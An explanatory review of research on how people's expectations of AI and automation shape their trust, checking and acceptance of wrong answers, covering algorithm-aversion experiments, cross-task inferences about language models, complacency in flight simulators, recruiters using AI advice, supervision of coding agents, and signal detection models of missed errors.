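Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans who make the same mistakes. They asked participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster, human or algorithm, from 1 to 5. For each forecaster, the table compares the control group's ratings with those of people who had seen only that forecaster's results. The human forecaster was a stranger in study 4 and the participant in the other studies. In studies 3a and 3b, the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers.

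| | Model: control group | Model: after seeing its results | Human: control group | Human: after seeing their results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Study 3a | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Study 3b | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Study 4 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Confidence in the model fell further than confidence in the human in every study. But people had started with more confidence in the model, so its errors were a bigger disappointment. In study 4, where people started with nearly as much confidence in a stranger as in the model, confidence fell by 0.32 points for the stranger and 0.44 for the model. This suggests that at least part of the difference comes from high expectations of the model rather than a special intolerance of mistakes by machines.

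People who had heard that the model was sophisticated had good reason to lose some confidence in it after seeing its record. Student performance is hard to predict, and the model's forecasts came within five percentiles less than a fifth of the time, earning an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10. People's mistake was to choose a human forecaster who was even less accurate. Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost people about 40 cents on average in the first study. In the airline studies, the humans' errors were roughly twice as large as the model's.

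Lower confidence in the model does not fully explain why people chose the human over it. After seeing the model's results, people were about equally confident in both, yet most chose the human. People were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, though this compares separate studies. Some of what looks like a reaction to errors may therefore be reluctance to hand over a decision unless the machine is clearly better.

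Yin and colleagues found no such aversion to their speed-dating model, possibly because of how the choice was set up. Their participants saw their own total score and the model's, and could then accept or reject its advice case by case. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw forecasts one at a time, had to work out for themselves who was ahead, and then had to choose one forecaster for all the remaining cases.

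Some users start with low expectations. Hutchinson and colleagues' students underestimated the automation at first and were pleasantly surprised by much of their early experience with it, but they did not raise their estimates far enough. The account in which users expect perfection and then give up after the first mistake fits Dzindolet and colleagues' students much better than it fits these.

### From one task to another

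A person who sees a chatbot get a sum wrong has to decide whether to trust its history essays less. The learning rules above apply only to a single kind of task, so they don't cover this case. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people carried some of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. People who ended one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate started the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate.

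The order of the tasks was random, and participants expected more of the AI when they had just done a task it was good at, so the correlation does not seem to arise only because some people are optimistic about everything. Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same each time and participants could not know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task.

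Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

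For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, such as one about a television comedy and one about arithmetic, seeing a model's answer to the first did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the second correctly. To find pairs that did change people's estimates, the researchers trained a small language model called BERT on the answers collected so far and used it to choose later pairs. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates 46% of the time and a right answer 32%. For example, seeing a model get a basic question about colours wrong made people doubt that it could answer a hard chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question right did not reassure them.

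These inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user of the first model may use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of the answers will be wrong.

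They found some evidence of this in real models. When they assumed people would use a model for any question it seemed more than 50% likely to get right, GPT-4's performance matched people's expectations better than that of seven other models. When they assumed people would require 99% confidence because mistakes had serious consequences, GPT-4's performance matched expectations the least.

However, the differences at 99% were very small. At that level, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 implies an average confidence of about 62% on those questions, and the best model's score of 0.392 implies about 61%. The researchers also estimated these beliefs with BERT instead of asking people directly. The result shows that people were too confident about what all eight models, now obsolete, could do, but it is little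 evidence that the best one misled them more.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most of an AI's answers don't change people's beliefs about how it will do on other questions. The likely explanation is that people expect some abilities, such as mathematics and physics, to go together and others not to.

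### Judging AI by what people find hard

People also believe that some failures reveal more about competence than others. Suppose a good mathematician gets 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a poor one gets 80% and 20%. The poor mathematician is then 20 times as likely to get an easy problem wrong, but only twice as likely to get a hard one wrong. Anyone judging a person should therefore react much more strongly to a mistake on an easy problem. But if an AI's success has nothing to do with what humans find difficult, both mistakes are equally informative.

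Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI as they would judge a person. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to a problem's difficulty for people. In December 2023, the researchers paid 911 other people to predict how ChatGPT had done.

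On average, users expected the AI to get 80% of the problems right, which was almost exactly correct. But they overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected 65%. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was well calibrated overall but lacked specificity.

The researchers then showed people one of ChatGPT's answers and asked them to re-estimate its chances of solving another, hard problem. People's estimates fell further after a mistake on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose further after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. The researchers estimated that a mistake on one of the easiest problems lowered people's confidence by about 5 percentage points more than a mistake on one of the hardest. The corresponding difference for successes was about 13 points.

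In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience would correct the mistake. Participants chose a human or an AI for each of 60 problems and learned after each one whether their choice had got it right. People found the blue problems easy, getting 78% right, and the green ones hard, getting 23% right. The AI got 66% of each right, so the best policy was to choose the human for blue problems and the AI for green ones. Someone who believes that whoever is better at hard problems must also be better at easy ones would choose the AI for every problem.

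At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both colours when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a "black box". The share who chose the best policy was 55% with the chatbot and 73% with the black box. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that human-like features encourage people to judge AI by human standards. Participants may also have liked a nameless black box less, and so been less likely to use it for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the researchers had picked success rates that made overuse of the AI likely. Using the AI for both colours also lowered the expected score only slightly. With ten problems of each colour, it would get about 13 of the 20 right on average, compared with about 14 for the best policy.

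The researchers found that the kind of mistake affected people's reactions more outside mathematics. They chose pairs of real answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parents advice vetted by humans but sometimes misunderstands their questions. Parents had rated both answers in each pair equally useless, but one was a more understandable mistake. For instance, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is no help, but it is closer to the question than advice on baby food.

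About 900 parents and expectant parents saw either understandable or strange mistakes by the chatbot Dewey. The strange mistakes reduced their belief in its performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Only about 6 people who had seen strange mistakes (1.3%) and 15 who had seen understandable ones (3.3%) went on to use the chatbot.

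Dreyfuss and Raux argue that these parents overreacted, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. But the parents had seen only the failures the researchers had picked out. After seeing a chatbot answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food, they could reasonably suspect that it might misunderstand other questions too.

### When easy errors matter less

If errors on easy tasks hurt people's opinion of an AI more than errors on hard tasks do, they should also make people less willing to pay for it. Anthis and colleagues tested this with the bidding method described earlier. Their 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger ones with forks. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of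 $0.50 for each success.

More errors led to lower bids, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. For someone indifferent to risk, a 90% success rate is worth 45 cents and a 50% rate is worth 25 cents, so bids should have fallen by 20 cents rather than 6. This fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that people revise their beliefs too little. But people's doubts about their own prompting could also have kept bids low, however many errors they saw.

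Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (the averages were 23 and 25 cents, respectively). But people's ratings of how much AI in general helped them fell further after errors on easy diagrams, so these errors may have affected people's opinions without affecting what they would pay.

The result is less of a contradiction than it seems. Dreyfuss and Raux found that mistakes in mathematics had an effect of only about 5 percentage points. At $0.50 per success, a 5-point difference in expected accuracy is worth 2.5 cents, which is close to the difference that Anthis and colleagues observed and could not distinguish from zero. Average bids can also hide what people learned. Someone who has seen the tool fail only on simple diagrams might sensibly bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and end up with the same average bid as someone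 who has seen it fail only on complex ones.

Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, which distinguishes alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. A calculator's abilities are very different from a human's, since it excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people know exactly what to expect of it and rely on it without hesitation.

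Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because users whose expectations are roughly right need fewer examples to learn the rest. But users can also learn an unexpected pattern of errors if it is obvious enough. In the experiment, a tool that failed on simple diagrams was poorly aligned with people's expectations, but the pattern was about as easy to spot as failure on complex diagrams. The two patterns led to similar bids, as we would expect if reliance depends mostly on clarity.

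The experiment did not vary how clear the pattern was, so it can't confirm this explanation. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which errors either depend on something people would hardly notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. They expect such errors to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. Many chatbot errors may be of this kind, since a user can see that an answer is wrong without knowing which other questions would cause the same problem.

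People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did react to the difficulty of the task. Those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on hard ones, and about 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely and had seen the same errors on easy diagrams. This analysis was exploratory, though the result held up after a correction for multiple comparisons. Anthis and colleagues attribute it to weaker prior expectations of AI. However, under the beta-binomial rule, a weak prior would make people react more to any error, not particularly to errors on easy tasks. Perhaps people who follow AI have heard that chatbots can fail at things like counting the letters in a word, so a failure on a simple diagram surprises them less.

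## How expected reliability affects checking

Users often have to check deliberately to notice an error, and those who expect few errors have little reason to check. Checking less can still be reasonable, because checks take time, often find nothing, and sometimes lead users to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When a check is worthwhile

The invoice example assumed that looking up the rule always shows whether the answer is right. Most checks are less dependable. Let p now stand for the error rate a user expects, d for the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L for the loss from an error that gets through, and c for the cost of the check. A check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so it is worthwhile when

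p × d × L > c.

Suppose Marta and Joel also use the assistant to summarize supplier contracts. Checking a summary takes 3 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an error that gets through wastes 60 minutes. Checking is worthwhile when p, the probability that a summary is wrong, is above 3 / (0.8 × 60), or 6.25%. Marta expects 2% of the summaries to be wrong. She does not check them because, at that rate, a check would take three minutes and save about one on average.

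If 10% of the summaries are actually wrong, Marta loses an average of 6 minutes per summary (0.10 × 60) by not checking. If she checked, she would spend 3 minutes on each check and lose an average of 1.2 minutes (0.10 × 0.2 × 60) to errors she missed, for a total of 4.2 minutes. Over 100 summaries, she loses three extra hours because of her mistaken belief.

Joel expects 30% of the summaries to be wrong. His estimate is 20 points off and Marta's only 8, but he makes the better decision because his estimate is on the same side of the threshold as the true error rate. He also stands to lose less time if he is wrong. An unnecessary check wastes at most 3 minutes, whereas Marta would lose an extra 9 minutes per summary by skipping checks if a quarter of the summaries were wrong.

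Checking shows the user how accurate the system is, a benefit the rule leaves out. The rule also treats every answer alike, although Marta could check only the summaries of her largest contracts, where an error would cost more.

### Missed failures in a flight simulator

In the classic experiments on complacency, people handled several tasks at once. For *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between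 low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those using one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

The checking rule can explain why the other tasks mattered. In the simulator, checking takes attention away from tracking and fuel. A person with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by checking, so it is worthwhile even when failures are rare. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes from a range of studies that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People may therefore seem more careful in an experiment where they only evaluate an AI's answers than they would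 be when busy at work.

The rule explains less well why constant reliability led to worse monitoring. It implies that people should check a consistently poor routine more than one that is poor only half the time, but Parasuraman and colleagues report a difference between constant and changing reliability, not between high and low. One possible reason is that people learn more from a check when reliability keeps changing, since what they learned ten minutes ago may no longer be true.

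People may also stop checking out of habit, without weighing the costs. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates human performance with a network of simple connected units. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of varying reliability and task complexity. It also reproduces the effect of periodically returning control to the operator, which can prevent complacency.

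Either way, the difference appeared only after about 20 minutes, so it is evidence of how people adapt to automation while using it rather than of what they expected beforehand.

### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray argued, like critics of the word "complacency" in air traffic control, that a missed failure does not prove complacency unless the operator looked less often than was optimal. Since watching a reliable system closely wastes attention, the optimal rate may be low. Suppose an operator's other instruments need so much attention that the best schedule is to check the automated system every 20 seconds, and each fault is visible for only 10 seconds. An operator who follows this schedule perfectly will miss half the faults.

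One reply to Moray is that the participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same tasks and caught more failures, so better monitoring was clearly possible. That reply works only if catching more failures did not make their tracking or fuel management worse.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task, by scoring how efficiently people divide their attention. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than others. Complacency may not have been the reason, because their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as people get used to automation that works. They may have been learning to handle the tasks together.

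According to the same model, the best strategy does not depend on how reliable the automation is. This is consistent with the checking rule if a glance is far less of a burden than a missed failure. If Marta could check a summary in 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes, her threshold would be about 0.1%, so she should check at an error rate of 2% as well as at 40%.

Whether a user is complacent depends on the real error rate, so Marta is complacent about the contract summaries even though she is neither lazy nor distracted. A more accurate estimate of that rate would solve her problem, but it would not help a colleague who already knows the rate and has no time to check.

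Alberdi (2009) argues that people often blame complacency for errors with more complicated causes. Operators can use a computer's help differently from one decision to the next, depending on the case, their skill and the computer's design. An operator who misses a failure may have looked at the right display and misread it.

### Confidence in AI and in oneself

In a survey of 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report the survey in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The workers described 936 times they had used generative AI, and all of them used tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025).

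The checking rule would predict both results. People with more confidence in the AI expect fewer errors, which lowers p, while people with more confidence in their own skills expect to spot a larger share of the errors, which raises d. If Marta thought she could find only 30% of the errors in a contract summary, her threshold would rise from 6.25% to about 17%, and she would no longer check when she expected an error rate of 10%. People may therefore check least in the subjects they know least about, where they are also least able to tell how often the AI is wrong.

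However, critical thinking involves more than checking. Lee and colleagues found that when people use AI, their critical thinking shifts towards verifying information, fitting the AI's responses into their work and overseeing the task. The survey also relied on people's own reports of their effort, which may differ from their actual effort.

It also does not establish that confidence came first. These were regular users, so their confidence partly reflected experience. Someone who rarely checks will find few errors and may grow more confident as a result. People may also be most confident in AI at routine tasks, which need little critical thinking whether a person or AI does them.

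### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and recorded what they did as well as what they decided. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and chose the applicants who were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and were told how accurate it was.

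Recruiters reviewed the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI, if they had one. After each of these, they learned whether they had decided correctly. They then reviewed the remaining 32 without feedback, for a bonus of up to $20 depending on their accuracy. They had to click to reveal each section of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure both clicks and time.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application, clicked more, and followed the AI's advice less often than those with the 85% AI. The difference in time was the clearest. The checking rule predicts this behavior for people who expect more errors.

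Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions. In the paper's model, a recruiter can act on the AI's advice or pay a cost to learn the right answer. The recruiter investigates only when the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds the cost divided by the value of a correct decision. This is the checking rule for the case where a check finds every error.

Suppose a recruiter thinks investigating an applicant is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI is 80% likely to be right about an applicant, the recruiter investigates and always decides correctly. If a better AI is 92% likely to be right, the recruiter accepts its advice and is wrong 8% of the time. The recruiter is better off with the better AI because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy, but an employer who cares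 only about accuracy is worse off.

The experiment only weakly supports this prediction. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, used Dell'Acqua's regression results to work out how often each group decided correctly.

| | AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The one-point difference between recruiters using the weaker AI and those using the better one was not statistically significant. Dell'Acqua found a significant difference on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but Collins notes that this difference only just reached significance.

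Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted everything it recommended. Instead, they overruled more right recommendations than wrong ones. The checking rule ignores this danger, and so does Dell'Acqua's model, which assumes for simplicity that effort always produces the right answer. If a check turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability f, it is worthwhile only when

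p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × L.

If f is 5%, Marta's threshold rises from 6.25% to about 12%. With 10% of the summaries wrong, she would then be right not to check them, even if her reason was bad. Similarly, the recruiters with the better AI made less effort, but their results do not show that they made too little.

More experienced recruiters did better than their less experienced colleagues when they had the weaker AI, but worse when they had the better or perfect one. Dell'Acqua explains that experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is always right.

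The experiment cannot isolate the effect of expected accuracy, because the two AIs also gave different advice and the recruiters had tried them eight times before the main part. Besides giving different figures, the instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the wording had more effect than the numbers.

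Experiments that give everyone the same system and vary only its description avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. Mayer and colleagues found that the description affected younger adults' reliance early on, while Barg-Walkow and Rogers found little difference in use.

### Supervising coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Supervising one is a little like monitoring the flight simulator, since the agent can take dozens of actions while the user does something else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users supervised the company's agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

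Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before handing back to the user. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users may catch fewer errors by interrupting the agent than their higher rate of interruptions suggests. New users who approve each action have less need to interrupt, so interruptions were likely to increase once people stopped approving each one. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, while 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

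The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published its findings in February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable probably did not use it that much. The rise in automatic approval may therefore partly reflect which users stayed, rather than changes in individual users' behavior.

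Less supervision can also be a reasonable response to a better agent. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. A user who can count on the agent to ask has less reason to watch, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not ask at the right moments.

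These records show habits forming, but not what people expected at the start. The 20% figure for newer users is the closest evidence of those expectations, since turning off approvals early takes some confidence in an unfamiliar tool. But some of these users may have used other coding agents, and someone with 40 sessions is not really a beginner.

Knowledge of the task seems to matter, as does experience with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that each message from an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Experts should find errors more easily, which is a reason to check more. But they may give clearer instructions, which would reduce errors, and they may prefer to check a larger piece of work at the end. Claude rated people's expertise partly by what they asked it to verify,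 so some may have been rated as experts because they checked.

Checking an agent's code is different from checking its actions, because an agent can delete files or send data elsewhere without leaving any sign in the finished code. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding agent users. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

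A controlled study suggests that such approvals can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test with 1,053 paid participants in which a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request partway through each session. Only 13.6% of participants refused it, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing these requests with automatic checks. The participants may also have had little to lose if something went wrong on a computer set up for a study.

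Moray's objection applies here too. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to read a request properly, reading it catches 80% of dangerous commands, and one command in a thousand is dangerous. Reading every request is worthwhile only if recovering from a dangerous command would take more than about three and a half hours. A programmer with good backups might reasonably skip some requests, but one whose agent can reach a live customer database should read them all. Reading only the riskiest requests would take much less time. In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies built with its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

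Records from shared software projects show less evidence of complacency. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared the work of 669 developers before and after they adopted coding agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers on projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. The developers who adopted agents also tested their code somewhat more and wrote descriptions of their changes that were 77% longer, although the agents may have written some of that text.

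The comparison may understate the effect of AI, because developers on projects without agent activity could still have used AI tools that don't appear in the project's records. AI might then have contributed to the decline in both groups. The records also omit the permission requests that developers approved while the agent was working.

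## Why users accept wrong answers

Users can read a wrong answer carefully and still accept it. Wrong answers often contain signs of the error, such as an odd figure or a step that doesn't follow, but right answers can look odd too. Users have to decide how suspicious an answer must look before they reject it, and that depends partly on how many errors they expected.

### Expectation as a cut-off

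Signal detection theory is a standard psychological account of decisions like whether to accept an answer. It treats the evidence that an answer is wrong as a number that varies from answer to answer. This number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for right answers and a higher mean, called d′ ("d prime"), for wrong ones. The larger d′ is, the less the two distributions overlap, so d′ measures how well the user can tell wrong answers from right ones.

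The user rejects an answer when the evidence against it exceeds some cut-off. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best policy is to reject any answer that is more likely to be wrong than right. Let p be the error rate the user expects. Before the user reads an answer, the odds that it is right are (1 − p)/p. Evidence of strength x multiplies the odds that it is wrong by exp(d′x − d′²/2), and the best cut-off is the x at which this factor equals (1 − p)/p:

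x = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.

Suppose Marta's firm now requires her to check every contract summary against the contract, as Joel already does. They are equally good at telling wrong summaries from correct ones, with a d′ of 1.5, but Joel still expects 30% of the summaries to be wrong, while Marta expects 2% and a third colleague expects 10%.

| Expected error rate | Cut-off | Wrong summaries rejected | Right summaries rejected |
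|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (Joel) | 1.31 | 57% | 9% |
| 10% (colleague) | 2.21 | 24% | 1% |
| 2% (Marta) | 3.34 | 3% | 0.04% |

Marta catches almost no mistakes, although she reads the same summaries as Joel and is just as skilled. Requiring her to check them has helped little because when a summary looks strange, she still finds it easier to believe that it is right than that the assistant has made a mistake.

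As with the invoices, catching more errors isn't always better. If 10% of 1,000 summaries are wrong, Joel misses 43 errors and rejects 85 correct summaries, making 128 mistakes. Marta makes about 97, nearly all of them missed errors. The colleague, whose expectation is accurate, makes the fewest mistakes, 88, but still misses three-quarters of the errors.

That result depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If missing an error is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct summary, the cut-off falls by ln(9)/d′. The colleague should then catch 77% of the errors, while Marta, who still expects 2%, would catch 35%. Expectations also matter less when errors are easier to see. With a d′ of 3 and both mistakes equally harmful, Marta would catch 58% of the errors and Joel 89%.

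These figures come from a model, not from observing users, so they don't show whether users actually move their cut-offs this way. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which prior beliefs and the perceived costs of errors and interventions affect how people interpret what they see.

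### What happens when targets are rare

The best evidence that expectations affect what people miss comes from searches for rare things, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in such experiments, making targets rarer has been enough to raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. Earlier research consistently found that this happens mostly because people demand more evidence before reporting a target, not because they become worse at recognizing one. False alarms usually fall at the same time, as expected if people are demanding more evidence.

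People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Users who expect few errors could therefore catch fewer of them, both because they look less and because they are less ready to believe that an apparent error is real.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling data missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up only 10% of the items, and combining more people's judgments did not reduce the miss rate. A majority vote helps only if most reviewers are usually right. If three reviewers each miss 55% of errors independently, the majority will miss about 57%.

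One difficulty in applying this research to AI users is that people in search experiments usually learn from experience how common targets are, whereas Marta got her 2% from a vendor. Evidence on the effect of simply being told is mixed. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, cite studies in which people missed more targets after being told they would be rare, though experience generally had more influence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites other studies in which telling people how likely a target was did not make a significant difference.

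In Tai and colleagues' experiment, 48 students acted as firefighters in a virtual burning building and had to remove explosive cylinders but leave similar harmless ones. Some trained with an average of six explosive cylinders and were then tested with an average of two. Although the researchers told them there would be fewer, they removed more harmless cylinders than people for whom the number had stayed about the same. By analogy, someone who has spent a year with an unreliable assistant might keep rejecting right answers from a much better replacement, even after being told it is better. The experiment provides little evidence about missed errors, because people in every group rarely missed an explosive cylinder.

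The other difficulty is that the effect often depends on feedback. In experiments described by Caruso and colleagues, people looking for road hazards or abnormal blood cells became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead counted more things as targets when real ones became rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that feedback can determine the direction of the effect when people don't already know how common targets are.

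Chatbot users get little feedback, so they may not learn that errors are rare the way people in search experiments do, but many already believe it. A user who already firmly expects 2% of answers to be wrong doesn't need feedback to set a high cut-off for judging an answer wrong, though none of these experiments tested people with such expectations of an AI.

### Omission and commission

Researchers studying automation distinguish two kinds of errors people can make by relying on an automated aid. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

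Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

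The researchers told people with the aid that it could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions six times. On average, people with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. People with the aid also followed an average of 65% of its wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six.

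Excessive expectations of the aid don't readily explain why people followed most of its wrong instructions. Afterwards, they estimated that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions had been right, when both figures were 94%. Anyone who looked at the gauges and trusted them would have had conclusive evidence that an instruction was wrong, so even a very low expected error rate could not have justified following it.

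People may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and still believed the aid. The researchers recorded their responses but not what they looked at, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. As in the earlier complacency experiments, people also had a task that demanded constant attention, in this case keeping a symbol on a target. Those with the aid did this no better than those without it, so they did not seem to be neglecting the gauges to improve their tracking.

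People with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for people without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but it could still do more harm than good if the new errors are more serious than the old ones. A missed engine warning, for example, may matter more than several late radio calls.

Among people with the aid, those who thought it had given more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). The signal detection model predicts this, but in the discussion Skitka reverses the relationship and says that people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Even if the published correlation is right, it doesn't establish that suspicion protected people, because those who caught more wrong instructions would naturally remember more of them. People who felt that the aid let them offload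 responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a stronger association for commission errors (0.66).

A second experiment compared students working alone with students working in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This may be because warnings make people doubt the instructions they see but cannot keep them watching for unannounced events.

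In a simulator study described in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), nearly all the trained pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Researchers had reminded them before the flight that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. Yet the pilots who shut down the engine said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The evidence people say they need before acting may therefore be a poor guide to how much they require at the time.

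### Physicians with flawed advice

In a more recent trial, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in AI protects professionals from a language model's mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

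The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference sources and diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Half, chosen at random, had access to the original recommendations. The other half had access to versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the participants' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

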